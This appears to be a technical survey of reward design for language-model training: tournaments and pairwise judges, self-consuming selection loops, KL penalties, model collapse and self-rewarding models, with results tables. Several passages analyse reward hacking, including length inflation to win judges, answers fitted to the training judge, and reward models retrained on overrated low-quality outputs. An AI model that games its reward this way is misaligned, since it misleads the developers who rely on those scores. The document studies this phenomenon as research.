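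A smaller experiment in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) gives a more believable estimate. It used Qwen3-1.7B as both policy and judge. The judge reads two answers together and scores each from 0 to 10. An answer's reward is its average score over its pairings. On the general instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 40.1% when the judge scored each answer separately, 41.0% when it compared answers with one randomly chosen pivot answer, and 43.9% when it compared all pairs. On the hard prompts of ArenaHard 2.0, the model fell from 6.4% to 5.3% with separate scoring but rose to 8.5% with all pairs. Comparing all pairs also required several times as many judgements, which may explain part of its lead.

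In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports. In their simplest design, eight answers enter a knockout tournament, which may run several times with a new draw each time, and each win earns a point. The algorithm rescales the points so that the best answer in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0. With a single knockout, the average reward is always 7/24, or about 0.29. With several, the average depends on how evenly the wins are spread. Yang and colleagues say the tournament reward curve isn't a reliable sign of convergence, and they rely on a separate benchmark instead.

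On that benchmark, the five methods based on separate scores averaged 39.0 after the first pass through the data. Comparing all pairs scored 46.3, and the best tournament, three repeated knockouts, scored 52.3 with a quarter fewer judge calls. But that was the highest of ten tournament settings, most results come from single runs, and the settings rank erratically. After the second pass, three repeated knockouts had one of the worst scores. The ten settings averaged 47.1 after the first pass and 51.8 after the second, only about one point above all pairs each time. GDPO, which uses separate scores, reached 50.7 after the second pass and had caught up with all pairs. The main tables also use the same 72-billion-parameter model as training judge and test judge, so a higher score could mean better reports or reports better suited to that judge.

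Contests therefore probably do help on open-ended tasks, but the advantage of tournaments over all pairs is mostly lower cost.

### Current opponents and fixed opponents

A win rate can show progress if the opponents stay the same. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and changing opponents, using a judge trained on 40,500 human-labelled comparisons. In self-competitive ranking, eight answers from the current policy compete against each other, and each win is worth 0.1. In anchor-guided ranking, each of the eight answers competes against eight stored answers from a fixed reference policy. The average ranking reward is always 0.35 in the first method but can range from 0 to 0.8 in the second.

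The table gives the scores after training, first with current opponents and then with fixed ones. "Reasoning" means the policy wrote out its reasoning before answering.

| Policy and judge | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 3B judge, reasoning | 36.4 / 35.8 | 8.8 / 9.8 | 55.6 / 56.8 | 54.4 / 55.0 | 45.6 / 46.4 |
| Llama 8B, 3B judge, no reasoning | 33.1 / 32.8 | 8.2 / 8.8 | 53.0 / 52.9 | 52.4 / 52.7 | 42.0 / 45.4 |
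| Llama 8B, 8B judge, reasoning | 38.7 / 39.4 | 9.0 / 11.0 | 56.6 / 58.1 | 55.1 / 55.4 | 46.4 / 47.8 |
| Llama 8B, 8B judge, no reasoning | 34.6 / 35.2 | 8.8 / 9.0 | 53.3 / 55.1 | 53.6 / 53.4 | 44.8 / 45.0 |
| Qwen 7B, 3B judge, reasoning | 33.2 / 34.5 | 7.8 / 8.6 | 51.2 / 52.8 | 58.4 / 62.6 | 48.0 / 51.8 |
| Qwen 7B, 3B judge, no reasoning | 34.8 / 32.8 | 7.6 / 8.0 | 48.6 / 49.6 | 62.2 / 65.7 | 49.8 / 51.4 |

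Wang and colleagues repeated all six settings with a majority vote of eight judgements per contest. In the strongest setting, Llama with the 8B judge and reasoning, voting raised the AlpacaEval2 scores to 40.0 and 41.3. Across all 60 pairs of scores, fixed opponents did better in 49, worse in 10 and equally well in one, with an average lead of about one point. The average lead was largest on MATH-500, at 1.9 points, and was zero on AlpacaEval2.

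Most of the improvement came from using contests at all. The baseline rewarded an answer with the judge's stated probability that it beat the policy's most likely answer. With the 8B judge and reasoning, contests against current opponents scored 4.3 points higher than this baseline on average over the five benchmarks, and contests against fixed opponents scored 5.4 points higher. The baseline still trailed on every benchmark reported when it was given as many judge calls as the contests used.

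Wang and colleagues argue that fixed opponents work better because they provide a stable target, whereas current opponents grow stronger as the policy improves, so the reward for the same answer falls. The difference is one point, but a single score on the 500 problems of MATH-500 has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the tables give one score per setting. Fixed opponents probably do help a little, since the direction is consistent. The reason is unclear, because the two methods also differ in the number of judgements. With eight answers and eight stored opponents, the fixed method makes 64 comparisons per prompt and the other makes 28. A better test would draw eight extra opponents from the current policy for each prompt. Wang and colleagues analyse such opponents mathematically, but their reported experiments don't include them.

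The mathematical argument also has a gap. It splits the gradient of the expected reward into a term for making good answers more likely and a "baseline drift term" for the change in the opponents. But when the opponents come from the current model, the expected reward is constant, so the two terms cancel exactly. GRPO computes only the first term, which is the useful one. An answer's reward still falls as its opponents improve, but subtracting the group average removes any part of the fall that all the answers share.

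### When every answer beats the fixed opponents

Fixed opponents stop providing a training signal once the policy consistently beats them. If all eight answers beat all eight stored ones, every reward is 0.8, so every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. If the 64 contests were independent, a policy with a 99% chance of winning each one would produce such a group 53% of the time.

Just before that point, the judge's mistakes have a large effect on the advantages. Suppose seven answers beat all eight opponents and one answer loses a single contest. The rewards are 0.8 and 0.7, and after the division the seven have advantages of +0.35 and the eighth has −2.47. One wrong verdict can cause this, and it is the same amplification of noise that Zhang and colleagues criticize in separate scores.

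A developer can resume training by replacing the stored answers with newer ones, but a reward of 0.4 then represents a higher level than before, so the new part of the curve can't be compared with the earlier part. Opponents drawn from the current model never become too weak to train against, because they are always about as good as the answer they face, but for the same reason the reward doesn't show progress. An answer can also beat the stored answers without being good. If the reference policy failed a prompt eight times, an answer that fails less badly can earn the full reward.

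An external standard can also limit which answers compete. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the policy compares its attempts at a programming task only with others that had the same test result, so no failed attempt can outrank a successful one.

### Cyclic preferences

Improvement against recent versions adds up to general improvement only if preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A judge can violate this without making a careless mistake. Suppose it prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria:

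- accuracy ranks the answers A, B, C
- brevity ranks them B, C, A
- tone ranks them C, A, B

Answer A beats answer B on accuracy and tone, B beats answer C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on brevity and tone. Giving each answer a single score cannot reproduce all three results.

Suppose the policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. C wins 70% of its contests, A wins 50% and B wins 30%, so training moves toward C. Once C is common, B becomes the strongest answer, and once B is common, A does, so the policy can end up where it began even though it beat its predecessor at every stage.

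Language models do show such preferences. *ELSPR* (2025) cites findings that even GPT-4 is significantly non-transitive as a judge, and that trying six prompt templates helped only a little. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines how this affects rankings of whole models, which evaluators often base on win rates against one fixed opponent. If preferences are cyclic, the ranking can depend on which opponent they chose, so the paper uses tournaments instead. Fixed opponents thus give training a stable target, but that target may depend on which opponents are chosen.

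Wang and colleagues repair cycles by looking for the ranking that contradicts the fewest of the judge's votes, known as the Kemeny rule. Leaving out the repair lowered AlpacaEval2 scores by 0.6 points with the smaller judge and 1.9 with the larger. The repair works when a cycle comes from a few mistaken votes. When all three verdicts in a cycle are equally firm, as in the example, the choice of which one to overrule is arbitrary.

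### The minimax winner

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives a principled defence of training a policy against itself. It treats training as a game between two policies, won by the one whose answer the judge prefers. The aim is a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cyclic example, this policy gives A, B and C one third of the time each. A minimax winner always exists, even when there is no best answer. If a single reward function explains the preferences, the minimax winner also maximises that reward.

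On this view, an average of one half is what the game should produce, and the proof uses it directly. Let s(p, q) be the probability that policy p beats policy q minus the probability that it loses, so s(p, p) = 0. Let p₁ to p_T be the successive policies in training. Swamy and colleagues assume a "no-regret" algorithm, which means that over T rounds its total result falls short of the best single policy's by at most Reg(T), an amount that grows more slowly than T. For any rival q,

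[s(q, p₁) + … + s(q, p_T)] − [s(p₁, p₁) + … + s(p_T, p_T)] ≤ Reg(T)

Every term in the second bracket is zero. Dividing by T bounds q's average margin over the policies from training by Reg(T)/T, which shrinks toward zero. So one model playing itself is enough, and in practice each answer's reward is its share of wins among the policy's own samples.

The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, which developers could use by picking a random checkpoint for each answer, but they normally release one late checkpoint. In the cyclic example, that checkpoint might give A almost every time and lose nearly every contest to C, even though the average policy gives each answer about a third of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover a neural network trained with clipping and division by the standard deviation.

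Even a true minimax winner is unbeaten only according to the judge and among the policies training can reach. If all of those policies give unsafe answers, so does the winner. Swamy and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks. In several of these, they generated the comparisons from a known reward, so they could measure progress by that reward as well as by win rates.

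## What repeated selection converges to

If a judge's preferences contain no cycles, one can work out where many rounds of selection lead. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop in which a model produces K answers, a grader keeps one, and the developer retrains the model to imitate the kept answers before the next round. Their motivating case was image generation. Midjourney offers several images for a request, the user enlarges a favourite, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, which later models may train on. The same mathematics applies to a language model answering a fixed prompt.

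### One round of selection

The grader keeps each answer with probability proportional to exp(reward). With two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Let pₜ(x) be the probability of answer x after t rounds. If retraining reproduces the distribution of kept answers exactly, then

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × Hₜ(x)

Hₜ(x) = average of K exp(r(x)) / [exp(r(x)) + exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_{K−1}))]

where the average is over K − 1 rivals drawn from the current policy. For K = 2, Hₜ(x) is twice the answer's win rate against the policy's own answers, so an answer gains probability exactly when it wins more than half its contests.

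Suppose there are two kinds of answer, with exp(reward) equal to 1 and 3, and the policy gives the better kind 20% of the time. Two draws are both of the better kind 4% of the time and one of each kind 32% of the time. The grader keeps the better answer from a mixed pair 75% of the time, so the better kind makes up 4% + 24% = 28% of the kept answers. Each round changes the better kind's share from p to p(1.5 − 0.5p), so it reaches 38% after the second round, 50% after the third and 99% after the tenth.

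Adding a constant to both rewards changes nothing, as with the reward models described earlier, so exp(reward) values of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same percentages. The better kind's share would rise from 20% to 28%, 38% and 50% whether it was an excellent explanation competing with a mediocre one or dangerous instructions competing with slightly more dangerous ones.

### Rising reward and shrinking variety

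Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(reward) rises in every round by at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of exp(reward) / exp(r*)

where r* is the highest reward the first model can reach. In the example the average starts at 1.4 and the variance at 0.64, so the guaranteed rise is 0.107, and the actual rise is 0.16. Selection works only on differences between answers, and it removes those differences as it goes. The variance tends to zero and the average tends to exp(r*).

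In the limit, the policy gives only answers with reward r*, in the same proportions to one another as in the first model. The proof assumes that the first model gives such answers some positive probability. On the failing prompt from the earlier sections, the probability of the text worth 9 would rise from 5% to 100%, but a model that could not write that text would again converge to the one worth 3.

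The theorem also assumes unlimited samples. Suppose the better kind of answer starts at 1% and each round keeps 100 answers. There is a 22% chance that the first 100 include none of the better kind, and a model that reproduced only what it was trained on could then never recover it. Real networks generalise, so they will usually still give such answers some probability, but the proof no longer guarantees that selection converges to them.

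Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on an image generator using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. In each round, they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane, the generator came to produce almost only airplanes, as intended. In a second, more worrying experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose, so nobody had favoured any class. The proportions still became steadily more uneven, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. Selection can thus remove variety even when the person who chose the reward didn't intend it to.

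### The optimum under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks like a different procedure, but it has a closely related solution. The objective is to choose the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref and β have the same meaning as in the DPO formula. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives the DPO formula for the reward, and substituting that in J gives

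J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

The optimum reweights the reference policy's answers, so an answer with zero reference probability keeps zero probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, though it can be extremely small. If an answer has a reference probability of one in a million, its reward must exceed every other answer's by about 13.8β for it to become as likely as all the others combined.

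Now let K grow in the selection loop. Hₜ(x) approaches exp(r(x)) divided by its average under the current policy, and after t rounds

pₜ(x) is proportional to p₀(x) exp(t × r(x))

This is π* with the first model as the reference policy and β = 1/t. Choosing among very many candidates for t rounds gives the same policy as one optimisation with a penalty of strength 1/t, and each further round weakens the implied penalty. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, because retraining only teaches the model to imitate the kept answers, with no reward or penalty.

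### Fixed and moving reference policies

With a fixed reference policy, optimisation has a definite end point. In the earlier example with two kinds of answer, if β is set so that exp(reward/β) is 1 for the worse kind and 3 for the better, the optimum triples the odds of the better kind from 1:4 to 3:4. Its share rises from 20% to 43%, and further training with the same penalty does not change it.

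If the developer instead resets the reference policy to the current one and optimises again, the odds triple again. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derive the general rule that the optimum after i such rounds is the same as with a single penalty of strength β/i toward the first model. Each penalty applies only to movement since the last reset, so nothing limits the total distance from the first model.

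| Share of the better kind after | 0 rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, K = 2 | 20% | 28% | 38% | 50% | 74% | 99% |
| KL penalty, reference reset each round | 20% | 43% | 69% | 87% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 20% | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% | 43% |

The fixed reference slows both good and bad changes. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers are harmful and the grader mistakenly scores them one point above the rest. At the optimum, harmful answers make up 6.9% of the policy's answers with β = 0.5 and 99.6% with β = 0.1. A KL penalty therefore gives real protection only if it is strong relative to the grader's possible errors, and even then it only limits how far the policy can move from the reference policy, good or bad.

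Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the end point for GRPO with pass/fail rewards, a fixed reference and no clipping. If the success rate on a prompt settles, it does so above the reference policy's rate, except that a rate of zero stays at zero. In his experiment, a model with half a billion parameters went from 21% to 37.5% on the GSM8K test questions and barely improved on those it had never solved. The overall gain was in the direction the theory predicts, but much smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation increases the reward's effective scale, and with the β of 0.1 that he used, the formula multiplies the odds of success by at least e²⁰, or about 485 million. Any question the model had solved even once in 50 attempts should therefore have ended near 100%. The run lasted only one pass through the training data, which didn't include the test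 questions, so the model probably never came close to the theoretical end point.

Developers reset the reference for practical reasons. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term eventually dominates the loss and updates shrink, so its method periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards shorter answers and refreshes the reference every few steps to keep the policy from changing too abruptly. In both cases, the penalty now limits how fast the policy changes.

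The looser tie does not have to make the results worse. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model as the ground truth. Resets raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter model. They also raised it by 8 and 16 points for two of the other three models, and barely changed it for the last (82.5% and 82.0%). For the smallest Pythia model, no weaker fixed penalty did as well, although in theory one should have. The equivalence applies to exact optima, which training doesn't reach, and Ackermann and colleagues argue that long training between resets leads to policies on which the reward model is more accurate. They may be right, but the benefit is not reliable. On a set of general instructions, resets did half a point better than the fixed penalty for one model size, and 0.5 and 3.6 points worse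 for the others.

Many recent developers drop the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to a fixed reference, when the reward is rule-based. Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues suggests this is reasonable only when the reward is reliable. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where it began at 37.5%. With a rule checking the answers, it reached 72.9% without the penalty and 72.4% with it. With a small language model as the judge, the trained model reached 55.5% with the penalty and fell to 1.9% without it.

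### Mixing in reference data

A developer can also hold the loop in place through its training data, by adding answers from a fixed source, such as human writers or the first model, in every round. If these make up a share α of the data, the update becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = α p_ref(x) + (1 − α) pₜ(x) Hₜ(x)

With K = 2, α = 60% and reference data containing 20% of the better kind, the better kind now settles at 26.5% instead of approaching 100%. This gives up most of the improvement in exchange for two guarantees that hold however the grader ranks outputs.

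First, every answer keeps at least 60% of its reference probability, so no kind of answer can disappear. Second, no answer can become more than three times as likely as in the reference data. Selection multiplies a probability by at most K, so if M is the largest ratio of current to reference probability, the next round's largest ratio is at most α + (1 − α)KM. Starting from 1, this never exceeds

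α / (1 − K(1 − α)) = 0.6 / 0.2 = 3

provided α is greater than (K − 1)/K. Ferbach and colleagues state the result as a bound on the KL divergence from the reference distribution, which is log 3 here. They also prove that the average of exp(reward) stays above its starting value when the loop begins from the reference distribution.

If 1% of the reference answers are harmful, a grader who always favours harm can't push the share above 3%. This limit is absolute, but it comes from the reference data and is only as good as that data. The first guarantee applies to harmful answers too, so even a perfect grader can't get their share below 0.6%. The required share of reference data also rises quickly with the number of candidates, and choosing among eight requires more than seven-eighths.

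These are worst-case conditions, and smaller shares may do well in practice. In the CIFAR-10 experiment that rewarded confidence, Ferbach and colleagues used two-thirds real images. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward rose for a while and then levelled off.

### Graders who disagree

The model so far has one grader with one reward function. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, let taste vary randomly, both between graders and within one grader's choices. They show that the loop still converges without reference data, and that it converges to the same policy from any starting point when the share of reference data exceeds (K − 1)/K. In the 60% example, the distance to that policy shrinks by at least a fifth per round. For finite K, whether the loop always converges with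 a smaller nonzero share is an open question.

Their analysis also shows that without reference data, a tiny grading error can completely change the limit. If two answers have rewards of 1.000 and 0.997, the first eventually gets all the probability. But if the grader overrates the second by 0.004, the second gets all of it instead. With 60% reference data and K = 2, an error of that size moves the policy by at most 0.4 percentage points, however many rounds follow.

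Disagreement among graders also affects which answer wins. Zhao and colleagues find that when the number of candidates, K, is very large, selection favours the answer with the highest average exp(reward) across graders. Suppose every grader gives answer A a reward of 1, while half give answer B a 2 and half give it −1. B has the lower average reward, 0.5, but its average exp(reward) is 3.9, compared with 2.7 for A, so the policy converges to B. When graders compare only two answers at a time, B beats A just 42.5% of the time, and the policy converges to A instead. The same graders can therefore move a policy toward a widely accepted answer or a divisive one, depending on how many candidates they see at once.

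### Graders who change with the model

People's tastes may also shift toward what models show them. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the grader's preferences move a little toward the model's average output after each round. Without reference data, the process can then end at any one answer, with the model giving only that answer and the grader favouring its features. If an answer starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and the grader's taste, the model converges to it. That answer no longer has to be the one the original grader would have ranked highest.

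They illustrated this on CIFAR-10. With an initial preference for airplanes, the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and cats came to dominate when the initial preference was for cats. But preferences moved by only 1% per round, so the original preference still had about 82% of the weight at the end. A grader with fixed preferences would have produced much the same result, as one did in the earlier airplane experiment, so this is weak evidence about changing preferences.

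With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to equal from both starting points. Wei and colleagues prove that a large enough share of reference data leads to a single end point, but the proof doesn't cover this run. At the settings they used, the proof applies only if fewer than one image in ten billion is a selected synthetic one, and in the experiment one in ten was. They acknowledge that the constants are worst-case values.

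A learned grader, such as a reward model, can change in a more harmful way when developers retrain it on the policy's own outputs. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes how the policy learns to produce low-quality answers that the reward model overrates, and how feedback on those answers then reinforces the same errors. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that when two models train on each other's outputs, adding more human-selected data to one of them can make it fit its own users' preferences less well, which cannot happen in the single-model loop. Enough real data still makes the pair converge, but not necessarily to a good end point.

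### Retraining without selection

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained successive models on their predecessors' unselected output. Rare kinds of text disappeared first, a stage they call early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. They attribute collapse to finite samples, models that can't represent the data exactly, and imperfect training.

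The selection formula helps separate this from the grader's effect. If all rewards are equal, Hₜ(x) is 1 for every answer and the shares stay the same from round to round. With finite samples, though, the shares drift at random until only one kind of answer remains, and each kind's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. In the example, unselected retraining would end with only the better kind 20% of the time and only the worse kind 80% of the time. A grader makes the better kind much more likely to survive, but the shares of answers with equal rewards still drift at random. The limit theorem's result that equally good answers keep their proportions is therefore unlikely to hold over many rounds in practice.

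Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. Performance on the original articles fell, but it fell only slightly when each generation also saw 10% of the original data. (Those runs also trained for twice as many passes, so the comparison isn't clean.)

Other experiments report that models improve by training on their own output. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) suspected that these studies and the ones reporting collapse differed in too many ways to compare, because the latter mostly used tiny models and unselected text. They trained OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters for three rounds, each on a billion tokens of the model's own text. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 59.9 to between 58.4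 and 59.0 for the smaller model, and from 65.3 to between 63.1 and 63.6 for the larger. The declines were small but appeared in all six settings, so weak models alone don't explain collapse.

Nakamura and colleagues tried filtering the smaller model's text by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. They trained on the low, middle or high third, and the best of the three only matched the original model's score of 59.9. Training on a billion tokens from a curated corpus with the same settings raised the score to 60.6. The selection model would predict that the perplexity filter brings no improvement, since a filter improves quality only if the property it selects for goes along with quality, and here that property was the model's own estimate of how likely the text was.

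Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-training probably works because people add outside intelligence to the pipeline through carefully designed prompts, task-specific sampling and quality filters. Their experiments show that the simple loop fails, but they did not run a pipeline with these additions, so they have not established which addition makes such pipelines work.

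## Models that score their own answers over several rounds

A model can grade its own answers against written criteria instead of filtering them by likelihood. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used such grades in a training loop in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. A frozen reward model can't improve while the policy does, so they had the policy grade its own answers and hoped that its answers and its grading would improve together.

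### One round of self-rewarding training

Yuan and colleagues started by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 3,200 top-ranked answers and 1,630 examples of grading. The data came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had written and ranked the answers. Because the collection has rankings but no grades, the researchers used a model fine-tuned only on the answers to write the grades, then kept those that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings.

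Each round then has four steps.

1. A model writes new prompts in the style of a few examples. In the main runs, a fixed chat version of Llama 2 did this, though the model in training can do it too.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model grades each answer from 0 to 5, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. An answer's score is the average of three such grades.
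4. The highest-scoring answer and the lowest-scoring one form a pair, unless they tie, and DPO trains the model to prefer the first to the second.

The experiment ran two of these rounds, with 3,964 pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second. The loop had some outside input from the human examples at the start and from a separate model, Claude 2, which compared checkpoints within each round to decide when training should stop.

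### Absolute grades, relative training

The instructions describe what earns each point, so the grades are criterion-referenced in form, but DPO uses only the order of the two answers. Grades of 5, 4, 4 and 3 produce one pair, and so do grades of 2, 1, 1 and 0. In the second case, training favours an answer that, by the written criteria, doesn't fully resolve the request. DPO also ignores the size of the gap, so a 4⅓ beating a 4 counts as much as a 5 beating a 0. A developer could require the preferred answer to score at least 4, but the policy would still determine what counts as a 4.

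The average of self-assigned grades is a poor sign of progress because each round changes the grader as well as the answers. If the average rises from 3.5 to 4, the answers may be better or the grader may be more generous. The average reward from an answer key doesn't have this problem because the key stays the same.

The grades also depend heavily on the wording of the instructions. Before any training in grading, the model ranked pairs of answers as humans did 65.1% of the time with the additive instructions, but only 26.6% of the time with instructions that offered five quality levels. Guessing would give about 50%, so the five-level instructions probably produced many ties.

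### Results of the 2024 experiment

The table shows the model's results before the first round and after each of the two rounds. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judged the model's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4 Turbo's answers.

| | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Pairs graded in the human order | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
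| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

Grading accuracy rose three points, although the rounds added no new grading examples. The test set had 541 examples, so each accuracy has a standard error of one to two points, and the rise is suggestive but not conclusive. Progress was less clear at the top of the scale. Before the rounds, 41.5% of the answers that the model gave a perfect 5 were ones that people had ranked first. That share was 44.3% after one round and 43.2% after two.

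The win rate is harder to interpret because the answers more than doubled in length, and judges tend to prefer longer answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model had written each one. The later models did better again. Some of the improvement was probably real, but people may favour long answers too.

The gains didn't extend to every skill. Accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 57.5% to 53.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution. Yuan and colleagues didn't evaluate safety, so their suggestion that later rounds might catch harder safety problems remained untested.

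### Later runs on other models

Later experiments also report a length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the advantage of longer answers. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) reran the loop on two versions of Mistral 7B in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a similar loop as a comparison method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, starting from Zephyr 7B and a Llama 3 8B model, both already trained with DPO. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran it for four rounds on newer Llama models, among others, in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*.

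Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate, in per cent. The groups used different data and judges, so only comparisons within a row are reliable.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 23.5 / 16.1 | 26.7 / 26.1 | 24.8 / 27.2 | 24.0 / 28.4 | |
| Mistral 7B | 10.7 / 6.4 | 12.6 / 7.3 | 11.4 / 7.6 | 10.7 / 7.2 | |
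| Zephyr 7B | 12.7 / 10.7 | 15.4 / 17.8 | 14.1 / 17.9 | 14.0 / 17.2 | |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.2 / 15.5 | 20.3 / 21.3 | 21.8 / 22.4 | 16.9 / 19.8 | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0 / 2.9 | 3.9 / 3.9 | 2.7 / 2.9 | 2.6 / 2.7 | 3.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7 / 6.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 17.0 / 15.7 | 17.5 / 17.1 | 19.9 / 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 / 12.8 | 29.4 / 22.9 | 33.5 / 28.2 | 33.1 / 29.9 | 35.6 / 32.9 |

Every model improved in the first round, and after four rounds the two larger Llama 3.1 models still scored above their earlier results. The other runs stopped improving within two rounds or got worse, for different reasons.

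Mistral 7B Instruct is a clear case of drift. Between the first and third rounds, its length-controlled win rate fell from 26.74% to 24.01%, while its raw win rate rose from 26.09% to 28.44% and its answers grew from 1,916 to 2,871 characters. A win rate on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the fall alone is weak evidence, but together with the growth in length it suggests that a win no longer meant the same thing. After controlling for length, the final model was only half a point better than the starting one.

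### Two judges inside one model

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's judgements. A DPO-trained model can score answers either by responding to a grading prompt or through the implicit reward from the DPO formula, which is higher for answers that training has made more likely relative to the reference policy. In the Mistral 7B loop, the two methods disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about as often as expected by chance.

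The model had just trained on some of these pairs. On those, the implicit reward should mostly reproduce the labels it learned from, so the disagreement is largely between the current grader and the grader from one round earlier. The disagreement seems more likely to come from both graders being inaccurate than from the grader improving between rounds, which Zhou and colleagues suggest as a possibility. On RewardBench, a set of pairs in which the better answer is known, the Mistral 7B grader was right about 50% of the time, and the Instruct grader about 60%. Mistral 7B probably stalled because its labels contained almost no information. With labels from a separate, frozen reward model, its length-controlled win rate rose to 15.9% over three rounds.

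Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to train the two judges to agree and to apply DPO only to pairs on which they do. Mistral 7B then rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, a better result than with the separate reward model. The remedy also compared answers in pairs instead of grading each one alone, averaged over four versions of the grading prompt and penalised length, so agreement training was not the only change. Without agreement training in the last round, the model still reached 22.7%, but it had already had two rounds of it.

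### When the preferred and rejected answers become alike

Even a competent grader can also end up with answers too similar in quality to tell apart. In the Llama 3.1 8B run, Wang and colleagues had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, score both answers in each pair. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank ninefold over the rounds. As the policy improves, its worst answers improve too, and training tends to make its answers less varied.

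Wang and colleagues argue that this removes the training signal. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the DPO gradient is

−β × (1 − σ(r̂)) × (∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l))

Here r̂ is the difference between the two implicit rewards, and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The middle factor only scales the update, and the final difference gives its direction. The paper proves that the size of this final difference is at most C × ‖h_w − h_l‖. The vectors h_w and h_l are the model's internal representations of the answers, lists of numbers that tend to be close together for texts with similar meanings. If the representations converge and C stays bounded, the gradient goes to zero.

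The proof guarantees that C is finite for each pair, but C could still grow between rounds. The proof also assumes that training doesn't change how texts map to representations. The conclusion is still plausible, since a model can't learn a preference from two identical answers, and it matches the result for the selection loop, where improvement slows as the variance in reward shrinks. But Wang and colleagues say that training collapses, whereas in their own run improvement slowed and the length-controlled win rate still rose in all four rounds.

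Noise may become a problem before the gradient vanishes. Suppose the true gap between two answers falls from 1.8 points to 0.2, and the judge's errors on each answer have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The chance of ranking the pair backwards rises from about 0.5% to 39%. DPO would still update the model, but many updates would favor the worse answer.

### Rejected answers from the past, preferred answers from the future

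As a remedy, *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* takes the rejected and preferred answers from models at different stages of training. The rejected answer comes from the original fine-tuned model, unless the current model has written one that scores lower. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes new answers for the current model to grade. The best new answer replaces the current preferred answer if it scores higher. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

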